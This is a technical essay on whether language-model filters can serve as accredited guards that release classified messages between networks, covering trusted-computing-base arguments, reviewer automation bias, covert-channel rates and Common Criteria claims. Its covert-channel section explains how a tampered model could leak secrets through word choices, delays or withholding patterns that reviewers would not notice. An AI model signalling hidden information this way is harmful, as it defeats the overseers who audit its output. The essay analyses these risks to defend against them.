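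Siebert and Good (1984), in *General Message Flow Modulator*, turned the design into a template by leaving the filters undefined. They proved that the modulator applies the selected filter to every incoming message. An operator can also switch to manual mode and pass or reject each message. A designer could use a neural network as a filter, and the proof would still hold as long as the network always returned an answer, but it would provide no evidence that the answers were right.

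Guardol is a later language for programming guards, developed by the defence electronics company Rockwell Collins with the University of Minnesota. Its designers left out infinite loops and pointers, which are hard to reason about, and automated much of the proof. Slind (2013), in *Automated Deductive Translation of Guardol Programs and Specifications into SMT-Provable Properties*, says one would want to prove that a guard finishes processing every message, that no message crashes it, and that no listed "dirty word" gets past a dirty-word filter. Slind's sample guard reads packets with a fixed layout and checks that the classification field holds a particular number, that the next field reads "US", and that the exercise number is 128 or 129.

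Later, in *High-Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross-Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements*, Hardin and Slind (2014) added rules about text in the form of regular expressions, compact patterns that each describe a set of strings. They proved that their matching function accepts a string exactly when it belongs to the set, but had not yet proved that the faster code in the guard always agrees with that function. They also showed how a programmer could specify a filter that replaces the word "monkey" with dashes, by stating that the output must never contain "monkey". Automatic proof of even that property was still future work. In their demonstration, the guard applied a regular expression only to messages entering the protected network. For messages leaving it, the guard checked the destination address, protocol, port number and one header value.

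*Guardol* (Gacek, Hardin and colleagues, 2011) gives an earlier example, a guard that walks through a tree of messages and passes each one to a dirty-word search. The search is an imported function, which a programmer must supply from outside Guardol. Like Siebert and Good's template, this guard leaves a slot for whatever judges the content.

These proofs cover format and listed terms because both are properties of the characters in the message. Meaning also depends on facts outside the message. The sentence "The tanker arrives on Thursday" may give away a secret position while the ship is at sea, but it is harmless once the ship has docked. The Message Flow Modulator must treat the sentence the same way in both cases unless someone changes the list *r*, and that person would already have to know which phrase was dangerous. A neural filter needs the same outside facts, but nobody has to predict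 the phrase in advance.

### A model that can only withhold

Suppose the organisation keeps its existing process, with its label checks, word lists and human reviewers, and adds the model behind it. A message leaves only if both would release it. Let *G* be the set of messages that the existing guard would release, *M* the set that the model would pass, and *S* the set that the policy says must stay. Together they release *G* ∩ *M*, and the wrongful releases are

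*G* ∩ *M* ∩ *S* ⊆ *G* ∩ *S*.

The right-hand side is the set of wrongful releases that the guard would have made alone. The argument does not depend on *M*, so it holds even if an enemy trained the model. Such a model can affect the flow of messages only by blocking good ones, so it can stay outside the TCB. The filter would have to be inside the TCB if it decided alone.

The argument holds only if the conventional code around the model enforces three conditions. The guard must reach its answer without access to the model's answer, the message released must be the one the guard examined, and the model must have no other route to the lower network. Developers can specify and prove these conditions as Siebert and Good did.

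The organisation also needs evidence about the model before it can tell the accrediting official that the guard and the model together miss less than the guard alone. Without that evidence, it can claim only that adding the model makes leaks no worse.

Even that guarantee holds only if *G* stays the same, and people have reasons to change it. A withhold-only model saves no labour, since the reviewers must still read everything. If it wrongly stops one in 20 of the 1,960 harmless messages, it also creates 98 complaints a day. A manager who has paid for the model will eventually ask whether the organisation still needs so many reviewers or such a long word list.

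Let *g* be the miss rate of the original guard, *g′* its miss rate after the organisation relaxes it, and *m* the model's miss rate on the messages that reach it. The new arrangement is worse than having no model whenever

*g′* × *m* > *g*.

Suppose the original guard misses one in 20 of the 40 messages a day that must not be released, which is two a day or 730 a year. Adding a model that misses one in ten of what reaches it reduces this to 73 a year. If the reviewers then stop reading, the word list alone lets half of the 40 through to the model, which misses two of those 20, and the total returns to 730 a year. If the organisation drops the word list as well, the total is 1,460, twice what it was before the model was added. In practice the model's miss rate *m* would also change, because the model would receive the easier cases that reviewers used to catch. Once the guard depends on the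 model in this way, the model is part of the TCB, even though nobody decided to put it there.

### Advice to a person who releases

Reviewers may want a model's help. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis note in *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* that people must review all government documents by hand before public release, and that the number of digital documents makes this impractical without assistance. An adviser model reads each message first and recommends "release" or "withhold", and the reviewer decides. The model is nominally outside the TCB because a person makes every release. In practice, that depends on how often the person would overrule a bad recommendation.

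*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured how wrong AI advice affects clinicians' accuracy. On cases where the advice was wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the advice. Giving advice selectively raised accuracy on these cases to 55%, but it led to more false negatives, which are real cases that the clinician misses. In release review, a false negative is a missed secret, so withholding advice when the model is uncertain may make the more serious kind of error more common.

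Results from clinicians may not carry over to release reviewers, and the size of the effect varies a great deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had participants identify something themselves, then gave them AI advice and let them change their answer. Among the general public, 9.0% switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. Military training may reduce these errors, and so may committing to an answer before seeing the advice. The experiment counted only errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect information. A reviewer whose software highlights suspicious passages is also prone to errors of omission, such as skimming a paragraph because nothing in it is highlighted.

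It is also hard to stay alert in release work. Suppose five reviewers each handle 400 of the 2,000 daily messages, and the adviser wrongly recommends release for one in 100 of the messages that must stay. The whole team would get 0.4 bad recommendations a day, so each reviewer would see one about every 12 or 13 working days, after some 5,000 messages on which agreeing with "release" was fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, and here reviewers would learn to agree with the adviser.

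The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while annotating data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can accept "release" with one click but has to fill in a form to withhold, the software biases the reviewer towards release. The organisation can instead make releasing take more effort than withholding, and have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's recommendation. It can also insert messages with known secrets into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. Without a measurement like this, an evaluator should treat the adviser as part of the TCB.

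### A justification that a small program can check

Checking a justification is often much easier than finding one. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) cites an early use of this fact, George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997). An untrusted supplier of a program must also supply a proof that the program satisfies the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient trusts only the program that checks the proof. Evaluators of A1 systems had a similar principle. In *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989), Mayer and Lu required a way to validate proofs independently of the tool that produced them.

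Several recent designs put a language model in the supplier's place. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the designer specifies what must be true before and after each action. The model proposes an action, and a small deterministic program checks the first condition, carries out the action and checks the second. If a check fails, the program blocks the action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies a proved procedure to a model's requests to use software tools. Its guarantees hold relative to the formal specification and the trusted inputs.

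For the example filter, a program could check the rule that a message may leave if every sentence in it appears, word for word, in a document that the organisation has already approved for the receiving network. The model would do the difficult work of searching a large archive, and would attach a reference to each sentence. The checker would look up each reference, compare the characters and confirm that the document is on the approved list, so a false reference from the model would fail. These checks are simple enough that developers could verify the whole checker.

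The checker would still release a secret if someone had mistakenly approved a document containing it. It could also release a selection of approved sentences that together reveal something none of them reveals alone. It would help only with messages that repeat old text, so a person would still have to review the rest.

A broader rule is harder to check. Suppose the policy forbids revealing a ship's future position, and the model justifies a release by translating the message into logical statements, none of which mentions a position. The checker can confirm that the statements satisfy the policy, but not that they match the message. *FOL-Proof* (2026) addresses this gap with software that independently derives the possible readings of an English sentence and certifies a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. That would catch many bad translations, but some sentences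 are ambiguous. "They saw the convoy with the new radar" could mean that the observers used the radar or that the convoy carries it. The software would certify a translation of the harmless reading even if the writer meant the other one. Even a perfect translation contains only what the sentence states, and an informed reader may infer much more.

Another language model could judge whether the translation is faithful, but that model would join the TCB, and the evaluator would have to measure its error rate. *Position* (2026), which argues for pairing neural networks with symbolic checkers, points out that soundness becomes probabilistic once the verifier is a learned model.

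Translating the policy is less of a problem than translating the messages, because people can check the policy translation slowly, once for each version, but can't check translations of 2,000 messages a day. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) allows a language model to turn written instructions into formal rules, then requires validation before anyone uses them. This includes checking that every relevant requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements.

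The checker also needs a trustworthy platform to run on. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes an access checker whose developers verify the mechanism once and need no new proof when the policy changes. It runs on the seL4 kernel, which keeps unverified components such as the network software from corrupting it. According to the published assumptions, the deployed version is not the fully verified seL4 configuration, since it includes unproved start-up code and device drivers.

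The model is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) in any design where the checker must accept some of the model's output about the message without verifying it.

### Release within a fixed format

A fixed-format releaser decides alone, but it can release only messages that fit a form. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) applies this approach to the actions of AI agents. Its verification layer rejects free natural language and accepts only a strictly typed payload. In the example, the model might read a request for supplies and fill in a form with ten fields, each with eight permitted values. Conventional code, of the kind written in Guardol, would then confirm that the form contains nothing else.

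The model is now in the TCB, since a form with permitted values can still reveal a secret. "Fuel: very large" and "Port: north" may be enough to locate the ship. The format does limit the damage from each mistake. A form with ten fields and eight permitted values per field carries at most 30 bits (three per field, since 8 = 2³), whereas a wrongly released page of text can carry an entire operational plan. The developers can prove that limit without knowing anything about the model, but justifying this role still requires measured error rates because they can't prove how often the model will make a mistake.

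### Rewriting and the covert-channel limits

A rewriter takes a message that contains a secret, removes or rewords the sensitive parts and sends the result. This is probably the most useful role, because staff could send many messages that would otherwise wait for a person. It also gives the model the most ways to fail. The model may leave a secret in, reword it but leave it recognisable, change the facts, or hide information in its choice of words.

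Hidden signalling is a covert channel. It matters if someone has tampered with the model, or trained it to pass information to an accomplice on the lower network. The Department of Defense gave developers a guideline in the Orange Book on how fast such a channel may be:

- Above 100 bits a second, the rate is "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a terminal could print.
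- Below one bit a second, the channel is acceptable in most settings, because such slow channels are often built deep into a system and removing them can be very expensive.
- Above one bit in ten seconds, or 0.1 bits a second, the TCB should be able to audit the use of the channel wherever possible.

A model that only outputs yes or no controls at most one bit per message. At 2,000 messages a day, that is 2,000 bits a day, or about 0.023 bits a second (2,000 ÷ 86,400). A model that rewrites messages can control more. If each message has 50 places where either of two words would do ("begin" or "start", "large" or "big"), the choices carry 50 bits per message, or 100,000 bits a day.

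| What the model controls | Bits per message | Bits per second | Under the 1985 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no decision | 1 | 0.023 | Acceptable in most settings; below the audit threshold |
| A form with ten fields of eight values | 30 | 0.69 | Acceptable in most settings; should be auditable |
| 50 two-way word choices | 50 | 1.16 | Above the usual limit; should be auditable |

These figures are averages over 24 hours, but the guideline refers to maximum rates. If all the traffic passes in an eight-hour working day, each figure triples. The yes-or-no channel then carries 0.069 bits a second, still below the audit threshold, and the rewriter carries 3.5 bits a second.

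The withhold-only model has the yes-or-no channel as well. The proof that it adds no wrongful releases concerns messages, and an accomplice who knows which messages to expect can learn something from the gaps. To use the full bit, the model would have to stop about half of all messages, which staff would notice within the hour. If it stopped only the usual one in 50, the standard formula for information gives

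−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits per message,

or about 280 bits a day. Delays are another channel. A model that could choose among 32 recognisable delays, or withhold, would have 33 possible signals per message. That is about five bits, or 0.117 bits a second, which is over the audit threshold. The guard can close this channel by holding every message for the same fixed time.

Low rates are less reassuring than the guideline suggests. A ship's position to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude takes 28 bits, so a model using the full yes-or-no rate of one bit per message could send it in 28 messages, or about 20 minutes. The rewriter could send it in one message, with 22 bits to spare. Its 100,000 bits a day could carry about 2,000 words of plain text.

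The rewriter's channel is also much harder to audit. A second reviewer can read a log of yes-or-no decisions and ask why the model stopped a harmless message. In a log of rewritten messages, the reviewer would see that the model wrote "begin" where it could have written "start", and neither word is suspicious. A human who read every rewritten message before release might catch a secret that the model had left in, but would approve a signal hidden in the word choices.

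Builders can reduce the channel by giving the model fewer choices. If it may only delete whole sentences, it can encode at most ten bits in a ten-sentence message, or 0.23 bits a second across the day's traffic, and a reviewer can ask why each sentence was deleted. If it may only recommend deletions and the original author makes them, the organisation again depends on a person to read the recommendations before accepting them.

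## Writing the claim to be evaluated

Evaluators test a product against a written claim, so the developer has to write the claim first. The claim is hardest to write when the filter decides alone. Suppose the organisation wants the example filter to read free text, answer "release" or "withhold", and send approved messages without a reviewer reading them. The developers could claim that the filter never releases a secret or that it very rarely does, and the two claims need different kinds of evidence.

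### Universal and statistical claims

A universal claim has no exceptions. If *F*(*x*) is the filter's answer to message *x*, and *S* is the set of messages that must stay, the claim is:

for every *x* in *S*, *F*(*x*) = withhold.

One wrongful release refutes it, and passed tests cannot prove it unless they cover every possible message.

A statistical claim concerns a particular kind of traffic, *T*, and allows some failures:

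P(*F*(*x*) = release | *x* is in *S* and comes from *T*) < *p*, with confidence *c*.

The left-hand side is the miss rate on that traffic. A confidence of 95% means that a filter whose true miss rate is *p* or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. The claim does not cover messages from outside *T*, and someone smuggling out a secret will try to write such a message.

The Orange Book's central requirements apply to every case. Its access rules bind every subject outside the trusted computing base (TCB), and the proofs at class A1 cover every state the model allows. Even its covert-channel figures are maximum rates, not probabilities of failure. Class B3 comes closest to a statistical claim by requiring "reasonable confidence" that few flaws remain, but it gives no number.

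Common Criteria evaluators already accept one statistical estimate. According to Patel, a vendor whose product generates encryption keys must estimate the min-entropy of its noise source from a large sample of raw output. Min-entropy measures unpredictability as −log₂ of the probability of the most likely output, so a source whose most likely output appears one time in 16 has four bits of min-entropy. The vendor must also explain where the randomness physically comes from and provide tests that detect a failing source. Developers of a neural filter have no comparable physical explanation, and opponents choose the filter's inputs.

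Fingerprint readers are a closer comparison, because they sometimes accept the wrong finger and their makers state how often. The Common Criteria Users Forum has a technical community for biometrics and lists AI as a possible subject for a new one (CCUF, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because people can reasonably disagree about whether a message must be withheld, but not about whether a finger is the owner's.

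### Why release is hard to specify

The US government classifies information as Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security. This definition, given in GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), an audit for Congress, requires a prediction about the consequences of disclosure. Agencies turn it into classification guides, which list what to protect and at what level, but reviewers still have to interpret the guides. Restricted Data (2013), a blog about nuclear secrecy, describes the process as having very little centralisation and leaving a lot to individual discretion.

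Reviewers also need facts that are not in the document. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020) studies a US rule that lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision. Since 2016, an agency may do so only if it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure. A reviewer can't judge this without knowing the agency's policies and current events. Baron and colleagues left the harm test out of their experiment to keep the task manageable.

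Harmless facts can also combine into a secret. Suppose one message orders fuel for Thursday, another gives up a berth from Friday, and a third reschedules a crew's leave. Together they reveal when a ship sails, so whether the third must be withheld depends on whether the other two have been released. The set *S* would have to contain sequences of messages, and a filter that reads one message at a time could not apply it.

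### How often reviewers disagree

Without a formal specification, the only standard for the filter's answers is the judgement of trained people. Baron and colleagues measured how consistent that judgement is. Two lawyers with expertise in freedom-of-information law, one of them Baron, independently marked 447 paragraphs from White House files. Baron marked 166 for withholding, and the second lawyer marked 229.

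They agreed on 372 paragraphs, or 83%. Two people marking at random in the same proportions would agree on about 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

(0.832 − 0.497) ÷ (1 − 0.497) ≈ 0.67.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The lawyers then discussed their differences and agreed that 222 paragraphs qualified for withholding. Many of the disputes were about talking points written for officials, and the courts had not settled the law on these.

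The lawyers' own miss rates depend on which paragraphs count as ones that must stay:

| Rule for deciding what must stay | Paragraphs | Missed by Baron | Missed by the second lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lawyer marked it at first | 235 | 69 (29%) | 6 (2.6%) |
| Both agreed after discussion | 222 | 58 (26%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| Both marked it at first | 160 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the rule itself. A vendor who tests a filter only on messages that every reviewer immediately called secret has also removed the difficult cases. Under the middle rule, even the second lawyer's miss rate would mean 263 wrongful releases a year on the example network.

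Less specialised annotators agreed less. In *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), three people attended a workshop and then marked 1,073 sentences from documents in litigation over the chemical company Monsanto. All three agreed on 66% of the sentences. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for larger groups, was 0.33. The researchers used the majority's answer as the correct one, so on about a third of the sentences, one of the three annotators had disagreed with the answer treated as correct.

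Evidence on classified documents is less systematic, and the results vary widely. GAO reported that inspectors at the Department of Energy, which has unusually precise guides, found only 20 misclassified documents among more than 12,000, or about one in 600. But the inspectors did not sample at random, and at some sites they reviewed documents local officials had picked. At the Los Alamos laboratory, they found classified information on nuclear weapons in one of 135 new documents marked unclassified, an error much like a wrongful release.

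GAO questioned the classification of 29 of 111 documents at the Department of Defense, which were also not a random sample. According to FAS, most of the questions were about whether the information met the criteria or why officials had treated similar information differently within one document. The National Archives audited over 1,300 documents that agencies had declassified and later withdrawn from public shelves. RCFP's *Archives Study* reports that the audit found 24% of the withdrawals inappropriate and another 12% questionable.

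Reviewers also contradict earlier decisions on the same text. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified records, has published hundreds of examples. Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon II* (2020) describes one in which an appeals panel released a 1969 military memorandum in full in 2009, but Pentagon reviewers later withheld almost all of it. These contradictions may arise partly because each agency's reviewers apply their own agency's standards, a practice the Public Interest Declassification Board describes.

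Such disagreement limits how small a miss rate anyone can measure. If the second lawyer alone had written the answer key for a test, it would have marked 229 paragraphs for withholding, including 11 that the lawyers later agreed to release. A filter that matched the agreed answers perfectly would then have appeared to miss 11 of the 229, or nearly 5%. Errors of that size would make a true miss rate of one in 10,000 impossible to detect.

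Developers can reduce errors in the answer key by having a panel re-examine every apparent miss, but this corrects the key only where the key and the filter disagree. If the key wrongly marks a secret as harmless and the filter releases it, the panel never reviews the case. A developer can therefore claim that the filter agrees with a named panel following a stated procedure, but has no independent standard for claiming that the filter is correct.

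### Requirements that evaluators can check one by one

The US scheme's lists of requirements work well for conventional products. In Patel's example, a vendor claims twelve cipher suites (fixed combinations of encryption methods) and the evaluator finds that the device accepts only nine, so everyone can see which three entries failed.

The tests are public, and Patel advises vendors to run them before the laboratory does. That is good advice for cipher suites, because a device that supports all twelve has met the whole requirement. The test messages for a filter are only a sample of those it will have to classify. A vendor who knows them in advance can train the model on them, and the model will pass without getting better at classifying other messages.

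The laboratory therefore has to keep its test messages secret, but the fourth part of the Common Criteria is meant to provide for objective, repeatable and reproducible evaluation methods. A second laboratory with its own secret messages would get a somewhat different miss rate. To make the results comparable, the requirement would have to specify how laboratories collect and label messages, how many they use, and what result counts as a pass.

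Some of a filter's behaviour can still be specified as a list of rules. An evaluator can check that the guard withholds a message if it is too long, has an attachment or contains a forbidden character, or if the model gives no answer. Patel's open question about what to assert in a requirement for a classifier applies to the remaining messages.

### What ISO/IEC 26160 may add

The international standards bodies have started work on this gap. A study of AI evaluation that began in April 2024 led to a new project, ISO/IEC 26160. Voting on it closed on 16 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP 26160*, a notice from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). The project is meant to provide notes on applying the Common Criteria's existing assurance requirements and evaluators' work steps to AI, and to consider a new class of functional requirements for AI.

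Such notes would explain the existing requirements, so EAL6 would presumably still require simple internals. The new functional class could matter more to the filter's developers, because a requirement for a maximum miss rate would belong there. So far, the project has committed only to considering the class.

In March 2026 the responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, asked the editors for a first working draft by 12 June and experts for comments by 31 July (*2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation*, 2026). ISO lists the project as newly registered, with a draft prepared, so the filter's developers can't yet claim to meet it.

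The same group is working on ISO/IEC 25959, which would be used to rate how capable an attacker must be to defeat a deep-learning system. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026) describes it as primarily for image recognition. One of the editors of ISO/IEC 25959 planned to cover threats to language models as well in *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (ICCC, 2026), a talk at the October 2026 Common Criteria conference in Rome. The group is also studying whether the idea of a target of evaluation fits AI at all.

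National schemes and researchers have made their own proposals. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, formed a working group in 2025 and wants international approval for its methods. *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (ICCC, 2026) describes them as generic approaches based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, and not tied to a specific use or assurance level. A vendor using them would still have to decide how often its filter may be wrong.

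Another proposal, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), relies on vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing of AI-specific assets, whereas most current work focuses on exploiting the model itself. Such tests could show whether an intruder can replace the example filter's weights, but not whether the filter, with its original weights, can recognise a secret.

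### A specimen claim

Until a standard supplies the wording, the developers have to write their own. The following could be a claim for the example filter. Its figures are illustrative, except for the traffic volumes.

| Part of the claim | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Policy | A message must stay if three trained reviewers who know current operations agree, after discussion, that version 3 of the classification guide forbids its release. If they cannot agree, it must stay. |
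| Traffic | English text of up to 1,000 words that staff write in the course of their work |
| Excluded inputs | Attachments, images and characters outside a fixed set; conventional code withholds any message that contains them |
| Not covered | Secrets that emerge only from several messages together |
| Attacker's access | A member of staff who can send 20 messages a day and learn each result, but cannot see or alter the model |
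| Wrongful release | On ordinary traffic, a miss rate below 1 in 14,600, with 95% confidence. A skilled tester with the attacker's access gets no protected message out in 20 working days. |
| Needless withholding | At most one in 50 harmless messages, or about 39 a day |
| When unsure | The guard withholds the message and refers it to a reviewer. It does the same if the model fails to answer within ten seconds. |

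The target miss rate comes from the 14,600 messages a year that must stay. Below 1 in 14,600, the organisation expects fewer than one wrongful release a year. This is an average and does not promise a year without any. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one wrongful release in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/14,600)^14,600 ≈ 63%.

For a 99% chance of a year with no misses, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 1.5 million. Even the weaker target takes tens of thousands of test messages to demonstrate.

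An average can also hide a complete failure on a rare subject. Suppose a message about a particular submarine cable comes up once every two years, and the filter always releases it. That adds only half a wrongful release a year, so the filter could still meet its target. The developers should list the few subjects whose disclosure would do the most damage, and state and test a separate limit for each.

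The limit on needless withholding has to include referrals. Otherwise the filter could achieve a very low miss rate by marking almost every message uncertain, and the reviewers would be back to reading 2,000 messages a day. With the limit, the guard stops about 79 messages a day, including 40 that should be stopped.

Reviewers can also release secrets that the filter stopped. Suppose the filter is unsure about ten of the 40 messages a day that must not be released, and the reviewers miss secrets as often as the second lawyer did. They would wrongly release about 66 messages a year even though the filter met its claim. The organisation needs a limit for the whole process as well as one for the filter, or the accrediting official will see only the filter's better result.

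### How a claim can leave out the hard part

A vendor can make a claim like this much easier to meet without improving the filter. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) explain how the format allows this in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*. A security target describes the threats, the organisation's policies and the assumptions about the product's surroundings, then divides the security objectives between the product and those surroundings. Some assumptions are unavoidable, such as that the machine stands in a locked room, but others are generous. According to a note in the Common Criteria (2025) corrections, evaluations typically assume that administrators always follow the policies.

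Patel warns that enough of these delegations "hollow the evaluation out", even though each may be reasonable by itself. Any one of the following would hollow out the specimen claim.

| Added wording | What the evaluation no longer covers |
|---|---|
| "Authors label every message correctly" | The unmarked paragraph, which is the reason for using a model |
| "Staff do not try to deceive the filter" | The attacker |
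| "Future messages resemble the test messages" | New operations, subjects and ways of writing |
| "The claim covers secrets stated explicitly in the text" | A ship's position that a reader could infer from fuel deliveries |

An assumption is acceptable if somebody can check it without doing the filter's job. An inspector can check the lock on a door in a minute, but to check that authors label every message correctly, someone would have to read all 2,000 messages a day, which is the filter's job. The specimen claim's exclusion of secrets spread over several messages also fails this test, so the developers should present it to the accrediting official as an unsolved risk rather than assume that someone else has dealt with it.

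According to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, the US scheme has required since February 2025 that a protection profile include the product's core functionality, defined as the primary purpose for which the vendor markets it. A profile for a guard marketed as detecting secrets would therefore have to cover detection. A vendor might avoid this by marketing the same guard as a secure way to transfer messages.

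Developers can also have good reasons to leave a model outside the boundary. Another talk in Rome, ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), starts from the view that under the Common Criteria the same input should produce the same output, which language models don't guarantee. In the long term, it proposes adding packages of requirements for probabilistic outputs to protection profiles. For immediate certification at EAL2, it proposes isolating the language model outside the product's security functions and having deterministic "mediator" components satisfy the requirements. This suits a withhold-only model, because the conventional guard still enforces the policy whatever the model outputs. If the model alone decides what to release, a mediator can check a message's format and destination, but the certificate would not cover the decision that its contents may leave.

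## Fixing the exact thing that is evaluated

When a laboratory measures a miss rate, the result applies only to the version it tested. A version number and a setup guide usually identify a conventional product well enough. The example filter needs a fuller description, because the same model can answer differently under another prompt, on other hardware or on a second try. The filter's *evaluated configuration* is the fixed combination of weights, prompt, settings, software and hardware to which the evidence applies.

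### Why the same message can get different answers

People use "nondeterminism" for three effects with different remedies: random sampling, rounding in the arithmetic, and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

Sampling is deliberate. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. If the filter has only two answers, and the score for "withhold" is higher than the score for "release" by *d*, then

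P(release) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d*/*T*)).

With *d* = 5.3 and *T* = 1, the filter releases the message on about 0.5% of tries. Halving the temperature reduces this to about one try in 40,000, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the option with the higher score. Randomness helps a model write stories, but it doesn't help with a release decision, so the developers can compare the two scores against a fixed threshold instead.

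Temperature 0 does not remove all the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same answers repeatedly. Their verdicts flipped 13.3% and 13.9% of the time at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at temperature 0. Rounding likely causes the remaining flips.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models split long sums into groups and add the groups in parallel. Their software chooses the groups partly based on the batch size, the number of requests it is processing together. A message's scores can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

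The differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse a near tie between tokens. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) saw one score move from 24.625 to 24.5, which changed the model's choice of token. The model then continues from a different text, so all later tokens may differ too. A filter that writes a page of reasoning before answering is more exposed to this than one that returns a single score. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier study of 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens and accuracy on one mathematics test varied by up to 9%.

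Even with perfect arithmetic, a filter would still be sensitive to its input. It might always withhold "The tanker arrives on Thursday" and always release "Tanker arrives Thursday". *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely by rewording the policy they were applying. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge classified the refusal as unsafe on every run, but as safe when an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. Of all the changed verdicts, 18–43% were in clear cases where the new wording was meant to be equivalent. The evaluated configuration should therefore include the exact text of the classification guide in the filter's prompt.

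### Making the answers repeatable

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the rounding differences came mainly from changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time.

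The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The engineers rewrote three kinds of operation so that each would add its numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 responses became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, and further work reduced it to 42.

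Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. It also made random sampling repeatable by tying each draw to a recorded starting number, or seed. Slowdowns can be much larger on a busy service. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-independent arithmetic cut the throughput of large models by up to 74%, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56%. Qi and colleagues instead kept the standard arithmetic and fixed the batch size and layout, which added only 0.5–0.8% to the response time of ordinary batching.

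The example filter can avoid most of this overhead. Its 2,000 messages arrive about 14 seconds apart in an eight-hour day, so the guard can process each one alone. The developers must still test that the output is repeatable, because Qi and colleagues found that even a request run alone gave varying outputs on one type of GPU until they switched off a default software component.

A "deterministic" setting also needs testing. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic settings of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch, how the software divided a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Three of the four configurations gave matching results in every comparison with one model, but all four produced mismatches under every kind of variation with another. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists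 the models its developers have tested.

Qin and colleagues also wrote a formal definition. For a fixed configuration, take any two runs with the same prompt and the same starting state for random draws. The system is deterministic if

scores*ᵢ*(run 1) = scores*ᵢ*(run 2), bit for bit,

at every output position *i* that both runs reach. They built a serving program, Vosti, and proved that it meets this definition, using 64,952 lines of proof for 14,043 lines of code in the main engine. The proof relies on the compiler and the GPU working correctly. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

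Most such guarantees end when the hardware or software changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 greatly reduced the variation between machines, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a method that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different GPU designs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reasonably calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". But customers who rent a model over the internet can't solve it alone. They can't see the provider's batches or hardware, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts still changed with a fixed model version and temperature 0.

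### What repeatability is good for

If a repeatable system's filter releases a secret, investigators can rerun the message and get the same scores. An auditor can pick a decision from last year's log and check that the approved configuration produced it. Two laboratories can run the same test messages and expect identical results, so any disagreement between them must be about which answers are correct.

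Replay also helps with a problem Patel describes in conventional evaluations. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed, and the evaluator has to rely on written notes for the reason. With the filter, the evaluator could replay the refusal and see that it came from the model's score rather than a timeout.

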